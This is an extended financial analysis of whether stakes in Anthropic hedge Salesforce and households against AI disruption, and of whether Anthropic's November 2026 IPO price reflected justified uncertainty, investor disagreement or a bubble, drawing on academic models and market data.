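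Shares in Salesforce, whose software helps businesses keep track of customers and sales, had fallen more than 27% in 2026 by 25 February. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed this mostly to fear of AI agents, including Anthropic's, and partly to wider economic trends. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was almost unchanged from the end of 2025. An investor who owned only software companies had lost much more than one who owned the whole index.

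### How much Salesforce's stake covers

Salesforce is a good test case because it owns part of the developer that its shareholders feared. It first invested roughly $50 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and joined every later funding round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become*. A quarterly report reproduced by OpenCapital shows that the stake was worth $5.1 billion at the end of July 2026, about 45% of Salesforce's $11.3 billion in strategic investments. In January it was worth about $1.7 billion, 22% of a smaller total. Most of the increase came from a $3.0 billion rise in the value of the shares.

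How much that covers depends on the size of the loss, which can be estimated from Salesforce's share price. The shares closed at $258.33 on 31 July 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026). A year later they were at about $183, judging by the value the company put on its staff's share awards. With 823 million shares outstanding, the fall of about $75 a share comes to about $62 billion.

| | Total | Per Salesforce share |
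|---|---|---|
| Fall in Salesforce's share price over the year | $62 billion | $75 |
| Anthropic stake at the end of July 2026 | $5.1 billion | $6 |
| The same stake at Anthropic's first closing price, estimated | about $9 billion | $11 |

The last row assumes that Salesforce kept all its shares, and it roughly adjusts for the new shares Anthropic sold. Even then, the whole stake is worth about a seventh of what shareholders lost. Part of the stake's value is money that Salesforce invested, so it isn't a gain.

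The fall in Salesforce's total market value would overstate shareholders' losses. OpenCapital's data page listed the company's value at about $124 billion after its spring report, 43% less than a year before. But Salesforce had bought back about an eighth of its shares that spring, which lowers total market value even if the share price doesn't change.

A future AI boom could do far more damage. If it halved Salesforce's July market value of about $151 billion, shareholders would lose another $75 billion. For a $9 billion stake to gain that much, Anthropic's value would have to reach about $16 trillion, more than nine times its first-day value. The stake would gain value in an AI boom, as a hedge should, but it is much too small to protect the company.

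Salesforce also increased its exposure in March 2026 by borrowing $25 billion, about five times the July value of its Anthropic stake, to buy back its own shares. It received the first 103 million at an average of $198.34. Each remaining share now bears a larger part of any later loss, and the company has more debt to repay. The decision makes sense if Salesforce's managers thought investors had exaggerated the threat from AI, but a company mainly concerned with insuring itself against AI would hardly have made it.

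Salesforce's business has not shrunk so far. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion in the quarter to October. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, called the company's seats "durable". But Salesforce then forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. At July's share price, a fall of that size would cut the company's market value by about $15 billion, more than its entire Anthropic stake is worth.

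It is also uncertain whether Anthropic's success would hurt Salesforce. Gerut quotes Benioff describing the company as "an early investor, customer, and partner" of Anthropic, which sounds more like a commercial alliance than insurance. Salesforce sells AI agents, and its customers can reach their sales data through Claude or ChatGPT. Better models could make those products more valuable, or they could let customers do most of their work in Claude and use Salesforce only as a cheap database. The stake is a hedge only against the second outcome. In the first, Salesforce's business and its Anthropic shares would both gain, so the stake would add to the company's dependence on AI.

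### The same shares in other hands

The next table shows three different buyers of the stake from the first example. Each spends 8 and receives 40 in a boom. The last two columns include the stake.

| Buyer | AI disappoints, no stake | AI booms, no stake | AI disappoints, with stake | AI booms, with stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company threatened by AI | 100 | 60 | 92 | 92 |
| Company that AI does not affect | 100 | 100 | 92 | 132 |
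| Chip maker that depends on AI | 60 | 100 | 52 | 132 |

The stake has the same average return for all three, but it removes the software company's risk and doubles the chip maker's. Buying it widens the gap between the chip maker's two results from 40 to 80.

Damodaran points out that chip makers, data centre builders and firms that sell AI products generally gain if AI creates large and profitable markets. Owning shares in an AI developer would not protect them against an AI bust, because those shares would fall at the same time as their sales. Only AI's customers, or companies that AI might replace, can use the shares as a hedge.

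Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic, so it belongs with the chip maker in the table. Gerut reports that Amazon had $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, primarily because of its Anthropic investments. A fall in AI spending could reverse some of those gains.

A supplier can still hedge a narrower risk. Cheaper computing would help Anthropic and hurt Nvidia, so Nvidia's shares in Anthropic might rise while its own chip profits fell. The shares protect Nvidia if AI developers end up with more of the money from AI and chip makers with less, but not if AI makes less money overall than expected. Chatbots threaten Google's search business but bring revenue to its cloud business, which rents computing to the companies that make them. Whether Google's Anthropic stake is a hedge depends on which effect is larger.

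### Households that want the same insurance

Workers have reason to fear an AI boom too, if it lowers their wages. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026), of the Federal Reserve Board, argues that one reason AI shares are expensive may be that households buy them as partial insurance against losing income to AI. A 2025 draft, then titled *Hedging the AI Singularity* and summarised in *Prompts-to-Paper*, reached a similar conclusion with a standard model of rare economic disasters.

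In the 2026 model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI. In the main example, it raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The owners of private AI companies receive the rest of total consumption.

Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the event and 32% after it. Since the total has also grown by half, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay most when households are poorest. Chen assumes that people dislike risk strongly, so that an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption:

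(1 / 0.75)⁴ = 3.2

The result is a price-dividend ratio, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend, for each kind of company. If there were no chance of a singularity, both kinds would trade at about 9.5 times their yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes human extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
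| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% yearly chance, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. The risk of extinction narrows the gap, because dividends are worthless if no one survives to spend them.

AI companies' faster dividend growth justifies only a small part of the gap. If households could insure themselves completely, so that their consumption rose by 50% along with everyone else's, the same formula would give about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for the others. Nearly all of the premium therefore comes from the demand for insurance. The premium also depends on households being unable to buy private AI companies, including ones that do not exist yet. If they could own a share of every AI business, they would share fully in the gains and would not have to pay so much for the few that are listed. By this reasoning, a large listing such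 as Anthropic's should reduce the premium a little.

Investors who value a share as insurance will accept a lower return on it, which raises its value in a DCF. If they accepted 8.74% from Anthropic instead of 9.74%, the simplified model used earlier would value the company at $1.89 trillion instead of $1.48 trillion. Buyers could then pay more than Damodaran's estimate without expecting more revenue than he does.

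This hedging effect works against the higher return that investors require for sector risk, the risk that AI as a whole does badly. Damodaran notes that in early November 2026 the technology-heavy NASDAQ fell close to 6% in a day and the S&P 500 fell 4%. Technology shares therefore added to investors' losses instead of offsetting them. No one has measured which effect is stronger, and standard valuations include only the sector risk.

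The evidence that households buy AI shares as insurance is weak. The NASDAQ has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the theory, but Chen acknowledges that higher earnings explain part of the difference. The size of the premium depends on assumptions, especially the 25% loss and how much people dislike risk. AI agents wrote the model and most of the paper from Chen's instructions. He warns that a separate result, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. The mistake does not affect the prices in the table.

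### How a hedge can miss

An AI boom will not help a hedger who owns shares in the wrong developer. In the first example, suppose two developers compete, only one will survive the boom, and its shares will pay ten times their cost. If the software company puts all 8 into one developer, it ends with 132 if that developer wins and 52 if it loses, and 52 is less than it would have with no hedge. If it puts 4 into each, it ends with 92 whichever wins. Salesforce is closer to having bet on one developer. In July, Anthropic was the only private investment that made up more than a tenth of its portfolio, so a boom led by OpenAI could hurt Salesforce's business while its investments offset little of the harm. Even a broad portfolio can miss the winner if that company doesn't exist yet.

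Competition could defeat the hedge more thoroughly, because AI can destroy a software company's profits without making any developer rich. If rival developers cut their prices almost to the cost of computing, customers would replace their software with cheap AI and keep the savings. The software company's value would still fall to 60, its stake would pay nothing, and it would be left with 52.

Taxes also reduce the payout. At the US corporate rate of 21%, the company in the first example would owe 6.7 on its gain of 32, leaving it with 85.3 in a boom. If it got no tax relief for a failed stake, it could buy a larger stake of 9.6 and end with about 90.4 with or without a boom.

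Governments might tax AI profits more heavily if many people lost their jobs. Chen considers an extreme case in which output grows tenfold while ordinary households' share shrinks so much that their consumption halves. A 30% tax on AI owners, paid out to households, would raise that consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted over a quarter of the money. Households with that protection would need fewer AI shares, so the price of the shares would fall. A software company holding shares as a hedge would lose part of its payout to the tax and receive none of the money paid to households.

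Shareholders can also buy the hedge themselves. Before November 2026, few people could buy shares in Anthropic, but Salesforce could offer its own shareholders a small indirect holding. Anthropic then set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). People who never choose shares themselves will probably own some Anthropic shares eventually through the index funds in their retirement plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). A shareholder with $10,000 in a software company can now add $800 of AI shares, or none, without waiting for the company to decide. Buying directly also avoids the corporate tax the company would pay on the gain.

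A software company that holds Anthropic shares can draw on them when its own business is in trouble, whereas its shareholders' profits on Anthropic will not pay its lenders or keep its engineers from leaving. This matters most for a company with heavy debts and few reserves. Salesforce owed $39.3 billion at the end of July, but it earned $2.03 billion in its latest quarter, so even a large further fall in its share price would be unlikely to stop it operating. It has less reason to hedge on its shareholders' behalf now that they can buy Anthropic's shares themselves.

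## Telling hype from justified expectation

A company that buys AI shares as a hedge may knowingly pay more than they are worth, as people do for insurance, but anyone who buys them only for the return needs the price to be justified. By late 2026, investors had argued for more than a year about whether AI shares were in a bubble, and part of the difficulty was that they used "bubble" to mean several different things.

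### A high price, a wrong price and a bubble

Suppose a young AI company has a 30% chance of being worth $100 a share and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring the delay, a fair price is $30 a share, which may be hundreds of times its current revenue per share. Buyers at that price will lose everything seven times out of ten, so the price will probably look wrong later even though it was fair when they paid it.

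| What buyers believe | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of success is 30% | $30 | Fair price |
| The chance of success is 50% | $50 | Mispriced |
| The chance is 30%, but someone will soon pay $60 | $50 | Bubble |

In the second row, hype may have misled the buyers. Hype means claims that go beyond the evidence, and it raises a price when it persuades people that success is more likely than it is. In the third row, the buyers pay $50 even though they know the company is worth less, because they expect to resell. That price is a bubble because it depends on the hope of resale and no reasonable forecast of cash flows supports it. The price is $50 in both rows, so an outsider cannot tell the two cases apart from the price alone.

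Some writers call any long rise in prices followed by a sharp fall a bubble. By that definition, nobody can identify a bubble until it is over, and a reasonable bet that failed counts as one.

### How uncertainty can raise a price

The Nasdaq, the exchange that lists many American technology companies, peaked in March 2000 in what most people now call a bubble. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) answers "Not necessarily". The paper starts from the terminal value formula, which values a business at next year's cash flow times 1 / (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate. If r is 10%, the multiple depends on how sure investors are about g.

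| Growth for ever | Multiple of next year's cash flow |
|---|---|
| 6% for certain | 25 |
| 5% or 7%, equally likely | (20 + 33.3) / 2 = 26.7 |
| 3% or 9%, equally likely | (14.3 + 100) / 2 = 57.1 |

Average growth is 6% in every row. The multiple rises because an extra point of growth adds more value than a lost point removes.

In one example, investors require a return of 20% a year and pay 50 times next year's dividend for a share. If they knew the dividend's growth rate, it would have to be 18% to justify that price. If growth could be anywhere within about seven percentage points of its average, an average of 13% would be enough. But growth would reach 18% in only about one case in seven, so about six buyers in seven would eventually find that they had paid too much, even though the price was fair given what they knew when they bought.

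Pástor and Veronesi compared the Nasdaq's market value with its book value, the accounting value of what shareholders own. At the peak, market value was 8.55 times book value. In one of their main cases, they assumed that Nasdaq companies would earn 3 percentage points more on book value than older companies for 20 years on average, and that investors required 3% a year more from shares in general than from safe bonds. They then asked how unsure investors must have been about those long-run profits.

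| Uncertainty about long-run profitability (standard deviation) | Market value / book value | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.87 | 25% |
| 3 points | 7.41 | 40% |
| 3.38 points | 8.55 | 47% |
| Actual Nasdaq, March 2000 | 8.55 | 41% |

They needed the last column because an analyst who can pick any amount of uncertainty can justify any price. Great uncertainty should also make prices volatile, and volatility averaged 47% over 2000, exactly what the model gives. The profits the model requires also have a precedent. In the best 1% of its outcomes, Nasdaq companies earn a little over 25% on book value for 20 years, and American drug companies earned about that for 45 years.

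The method also works for most of the large companies tested, including Microsoft, Intel and Dell, but it fails for Amazon and the travel site Priceline. Even with generous profit forecasts, matching their prices requires assuming so much uncertainty that their shares should have had volatility of 147% and 192% respectively. Amazon's price was therefore one of the hardest to justify at the time, although its shares were the best investment of the group over the next two decades.

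### Objections to the uncertainty argument

The volatility check is weaker than it looks, because a bubble would also make prices volatile. Analysts also have a lot of freedom in choosing the inputs. If the extra profits last 15 years instead of 20, the Nasdaq companies must out-earn older ones by 5 percentage points, rather than 3, to justify their prices.

The argument also assumes that investors don't ask for a higher return when they are less sure. In the first example, raising r from 10% to 10.25% lowers the multiple from 26.7 to 24.9, which cancels the gain. The largest effects come from growth rates that cannot last. Most of the 57.1 in the third row comes from a company growing 9% a year forever.

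By October 2002 the Nasdaq index had fallen 78%, to its August 1996 level. At a volatility of 47%, a fall that large in 31 months has very roughly a one in forty chance. That is unlikely but not absurd, so the crash by itself doesn't refute the model.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, a later paper by Pástor and Veronesi, tries to explain the fall in share prices as well as the rise. In this model, too, investors are rational, but a new technology is at first a small gamble for the economy. If it spreads, everyone comes to depend on it, and investors demand a higher return for a risk they can no longer avoid. Share prices can then drop even though the technology has succeeded, so rational investing can produce a price chart that looks like a bubble.

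The uncertainty argument applies to Anthropic to a limited extent. If its revenue grew 35% a year, it would rise from $50 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2036. If growth is instead equally likely to be 25% or 45% a year, revenue in 2036 would be $0.47 trillion or $2.05 trillion, for an average of $1.26 trillion. The simplified model used in earlier sections then gives an average value of $1.86 trillion instead of about $1.5 trillion. An analyst who forecasts one typical growth rate misses this extra value, but one who has already averaged over good and bad revenue cases would count it twice by adding it. Not every developer can claim it either, since the big market delusion begins when buyers price each competitor as the likely winner.

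### When optimists set the price

A rival explanation starts from disagreement among investors. The economist Edward Miller pointed out in 1977 that someone who thinks a share is worth less than its price can decline to buy it, but has no easy way to push the price down. Betting against it means short selling, in which an investor borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Short sellers pay a fee, may have to return the share when the lender asks, and face unlimited losses if the price keeps rising. Short selling is not possible at all with most private companies.

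Suppose ten investors can each buy 10 shares. Their estimates of a share's value run from $10 to $100 in steps of $10 and average $55.

| Situation | Price |
|---|---|
| 30 shares exist | $80 |
| 30 shares exist, but opinions range only from $46 to $64 | $60 |
| Pessimists borrow and sell 30 more shares | $50 |

In the first row, the three most optimistic investors hold all the shares, and the price is the most that the least optimistic of those three will pay. The other seven investors' opinions don't affect it. If everyone learns more and their valuations converge, the price falls by a quarter, even though the average valuation is still $55.

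José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong extended this in 2003 by letting investors change their minds. Suppose two groups both think a share is worth $100 today. After news arrives next month, one group will think it is worth $120 and the other $80, because each trusts its own reading too much. Neither knows yet which group will be the optimistic one. If the optimists can always afford to buy all the shares, next month's price will be $120 either way. Both groups will therefore pay close to $120 now for a share they value at $100, and the extra $20 is a bubble in the strict sense. The model also predicts heavy trading, since the shares keep passing to whoever is most optimistic.

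Uncertainty raises the price in both accounts, but they differ on how buyers do on average. According to Pástor and Veronesi, buyers earn a fair return, with a few large gains making up for many losses. In Miller's account they lose money, because the price falls towards the general opinion once doubters can sell. Pástor and Veronesi object that studies attributing the 1990s prices to limits on short selling never showed that the effect was big enough. The criticism is fair, but their own model reaches the same prices only with optimistic inputs.

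### Adding ".com" to a name

Some investor behaviour in the 1990s is very hard to explain as careful forecasting. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed their names to sound like internet businesses. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than would normally be expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet.

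After the crash, companies began to remove ".com" from their names. Rau reports in *Name Changes* that their shares gained about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. If adding ".com" had carried real news about future profits, removing it should have been bad news. Pástor and Veronesi themselves cite the original study as a good example of apparent irrationality.

The study has two limits. It found no sign that the gains later reversed, but the announcements came in 1998 and 1999, while internet shares were still booming. The fund manager and former finance professor Owen Lamont also notes, in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, that almost all of the 95 companies traded outside the main exchanges. Foolish investment in such tiny companies doesn't show that investors were also wrong about large ones like Microsoft.

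The closest AI equivalent came in April 2026, when Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes, said that it would rent out computing power for AI and change its name to NewBird AI. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the company had no experience in the field and had recently agreed to sell itself for $39 million. Its shares rose 582% that day, taking its value from $22 million to $148 million. It had also secured $50 million of new financing, but that would explain less than half of the rise even if the money had been a gift. Soon afterwards Myseum, a company with annual revenue of $550, added ".AI" to its name and its shares gained 129%.

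Lamont found 33 AI-themed name changes on the main American exchanges since 2023. As far as he knew, the others he listed had not produced spectacular jumps. So AI name changes have not yet shown the broad effect that Cooper and colleagues measured. Allbirds was also already well known to small investors, which may explain much of the excitement.

Evidence from China is more systematic. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compared what Chinese companies said about AI with what they actually invested in it. Companies that talked more about AI tended to have higher share prices in the week around an announcement. Over the next 180 days that premium disappeared, and the companies that had exaggerated did markedly worse. Real investment in AI was associated with higher returns.

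Lamont treats name changes as a small clue to the value of large companies. He thinks the wild trading in tiny internet stocks in 1999 helped show that investors were overpaying for Cisco, a large and profitable maker of network equipment. By the same reasoning, Allbirds is slightly relevant to valuing Nvidia or Anthropic, though both have billions in sales, which a name change could not produce.

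### Anthropic's price in 2026

In May 2026, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. By August, people were talking about a listing at $2 trillion, though nobody had bought shares at that valuation. On 18 November, the company set its offer price at $83, above the proposed range according to Inquisitr, and trading began the next day.

The table uses about 13.2 billion basic shares and 18.0 billion fully diluted shares. Its last column shows the 2036 revenue needed to justify the fully diluted value under the simplified model, with an operating margin of 27.5%.

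| Date | Share price | Basic value | Fully diluted value | Revenue needed in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, private round | | | $0.97 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
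| 3 December, close | about $82.80 | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $1.21 trillion | $1.65 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The December prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), which gives the closing price on 4 December and a gain of 10.98% that day. The shares must therefore have closed just below the offer price on 3 December.

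News reports of Anthropic's value at its first close differ by almost half a trillion dollars. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives the basic value, while the Associated Press gives the fully diluted value of $1.75 trillion, and both are correct. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed a market value of $1.27 trillion but only 7.58 billion shares. Multiplying that count by the price gives about $0.7 trillion, so the count may cover only some of the share classes.

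Damodaran's estimate of $1.48 trillion is above the market value at the first close if that value is based on the basic share count, but below it if based on the fully diluted count. The next table therefore puts several earlier estimates on the fully diluted basis.

| Estimate | Total value | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, October | $1.48 trillion | $82 |
| PitchBook, bull case, June | $1.15–1.65 trillion | $64–92 |
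| PitchBook, base case, June | $0.55–0.88 trillion | $31–49 |
| New Constructs, low case, October | $0.14 trillion | $8 |

Estimates that leave out the money Anthropic raised in November should be up to $7 a share higher. Even then, only the top of PitchBook's bull case reaches the first closing price of $97.17, and none reaches the opening price.

### Which account fits

Much of Anthropic's rise fits the idea that investors were learning about an uncertain business. The May valuation was about 21 times annualised revenue of $47 billion. The multiple was about the same at the offer price, when sales were much higher. If buyers had been paying mainly for the chance to resell, the multiple would probably have risen as excitement grew. It stayed about level, although a multiple of 20 could have been too high all along.

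The retreat from $2 trillion also followed real news, an amended prospectus that showed slower growth. Nvidia's value fell as well, from just over $5 trillion in August to $3.6 trillion when Anthropic listed. That fall of more than a quarter was similar to Anthropic's drop from $2 trillion to its offer value.

The first weeks of trading are harder to explain that way. Between the opening on 19 November and the close on 3 December, the price fell 26%, and the revenue needed to justify it dropped by roughly $360 billion a year. Anthropic published no new quarterly results in those two weeks. In the simplified model, a rise in the required return from about 8.5% to 9.7% would produce the same fall in price. Investors became more nervous about AI, so some rise is plausible, but a rise of that size is large for two weeks.

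Disagreement explains this period better. The 980 million shares in the offering were about 7% of the basic total, so a small group of enthusiasts could set the price for the whole company. By 12:17 on the first day, soon after trading began, 312 million shares had changed hands, nearly a third of the offering, according to Google Finance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Altman has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI plans to list in 2027, but Miller's argument depends on such a shortage.

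None of this is conclusive. First-day trading is heavy in most large listings, and shares in ordinary companies often jump when they start trading. The wider market was also falling on the day Anthropic closed up 17%. Stan reports that American share indexes reached seven-month lows on 19 November because of worries about AI.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

The forecasting company FutureSearch tried several times to predict what Anthropic would trade for, which is a different task from estimating what it is worth. FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) records the results and uses the basic value of $1.28 trillion as the outcome.

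| Forecast | Latest run rate | Median forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | $19 billion | $560 billion | 56% |
| 8 April | $30 billion | $643 billion | 50% |
| June | $47 billion | $1.10 trillion | 14% |

On 8 April, FutureSearch gave a 10% chance that Anthropic's first-day value would exceed $1.04 trillion. The actual value was nearly a quarter higher than that. One miss doesn't prove that FutureSearch was overconfident, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

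FutureSearch's 8 April forecast was too low because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. The forecast was 21 times the run rate at the time, while Anthropic's first basic close was about 17 to 19 times its autumn run rate, depending on whether one annualises September's estimated sales or the whole third quarter. Investors therefore paid a slightly lower multiple than FutureSearch expected. Someone who saw only the forecast and the close might have attributed the whole difference to hype.

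The June forecast was much better, but it was also easier to make, because private investors had just valued the company at $965 billion. Repeating that figure would have missed by 25%. The forecast's 14% error depends on which shares one counts. Against the fully diluted closing value of $1.75 trillion, the forecast was 37% too low.

### The argument over a bubble

Bernstein and Cummings argue against Anthropic's price because they estimate it requires $519 billion in revenue in 2031. Sales would have to grow 60% a year for five years, from about $50 billion in 2026, and Anthropic would also have to match the profit margins of today's technology giants. Business history gives almost no reason to treat that as the normal outcome.

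The best reply is that the price may reflect a demanding forecast of the company's growth. Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, and if it reached that level, it would then need to grow about 39% a year for three years. Anthropic was selling its own shares, which is a reason to be wary of its projection, but its sales had also exceeded most outside forecasts. Damodaran's valuation, which also rests on explicit assumptions, roughly supports the offer price. The growth records of other large companies suggest that these assumptions are too hopeful, but that alone doesn't make the price a bubble in the strict sense. Bernstein and Cummings give good reason to think the shares were overpriced, but their calculation doesn't show that buyers were counting on resale.

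For that, one has to look at how people behave. Acadian Asset Management's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* sets out Lamont's four signs:

- Prices are unreasonably high by past standards.
- Unusually many people say prices are too high but will rise further.
- Companies are selling unusually many new shares.
- New investors are pouring money in.

The second sign is the closest to a direct test for a bubble, because it involves people buying at prices they don't think are justified. The third is based on the idea that companies know their own business best and sell shares when buyers will overpay.

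In February, Lamont told Fortune (2026) that there was "not a bubble yet", because the third sign was missing. American companies were buying back about $1 trillion of their own shares. The Irish Times' *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* (2025) had made the same argument two months earlier, noting that only one of the five largest American companies was issuing shares, whereas in the late 1990s the biggest firms had sold as many as they could. Lamont had already written in Acadian Asset Management's *Bubble Watch, Part 4* that a huge wave of listings in 2026 would be a sign that the bubble had arrived.

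The wave of share sales then came. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, the chip maker SK Hynix $26.5 billion in July, and Anthropic $81.3 billion in November, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June Lamont was warning of a "season of chaos". The gap between the best and worst shares in a month had reached 15% to 16%, about twice the average since 1995, and had been wider in only two months, both around the dot-com peak. Analysts expected the profits of large American companies to grow 20.2% a year over the long term, more than the 18.6% they expected in 2000. Since 1985 they have predicted 13% on average, while actual growth has averaged about 7%. Over five years, profits would multiply by 2.5 at 20.2% a year, but by only 1.4 at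 7%.

Lamont still declined to call it a bubble, and there are good reasons for caution. Goldman Sachs expected listings to raise a record $225 billion in 2026, but that is less than a quarter of the buybacks, so companies as a group may still have been returning more money to shareholders than they raised. AI developers also need enormous sums for computing and would sell shares even at a fair price. Pástor and Veronesi argue that high uncertainty by itself leads more young companies to list. The third sign is therefore weaker evidence in an industry that needs so much money than it would be elsewhere.

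Current profits may also make shares look less expensive than they are. When Amazon buys $10 billion of chips that last five years, Nvidia might report $6 billion of profit immediately, while Amazon deducts only $2 billion a year. The purchase adds $4 billion to their combined profit in the first year, even if no AI customer has paid yet, and subtracts $2 billion in each of the next four. Damodaran thinks this has raised the total earnings of American companies and supported share prices. A price-to-earnings ratio that looks reasonable during the building boom could look much worse once spending slows.

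The Bank of England has warned that companies are adding to the risks in the financial system by borrowing heavily to pay for that AI spending.

Lamont defends the spending as a "rational gamble", like drilling for oil or building railways, where companies often build too much without anyone being irrational. This is a good argument against calling it a bubble, but a weak answer to the Bank's concern. A rational gamble can still fail, and lenders suffer the same losses whether or not the original share price was fair, so a regulator has reason to worry about heavy borrowing either way.

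### What one company's price can show

Anthropic's eventual success or failure will be only weak evidence of whether buyers overpaid in 2026. In the earlier example of a $30 share that pays $100 or nothing, an observer might think it equally likely that the price is fair, with a 30% chance of success, or far too high, with only a 10% chance. If the company fails, the observer should raise the probability that the share was overpriced from 50% to just 56%, since failure was likely in either case. If it succeeds, the probability should fall to 25%.

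The outcomes of many companies would show sooner than the outcome of one whether the price was too high. If twenty unrelated companies at that price all failed, the probability that they were overpriced would be over 99%. But AI companies share the risk of weak demand, so even a general collapse would be closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

Price changes on particular dates can be better evidence of hype than the price itself. Staff and early investors usually can't sell their shares until some months after a listing. The end of that wait brings many more shares to the market but no news about AI, and everyone knows the date in advance. Anthropic's price should hardly move then if it reflects a broad average of opinion, but it should fall if a few optimists have been setting it while doubters couldn't sell.
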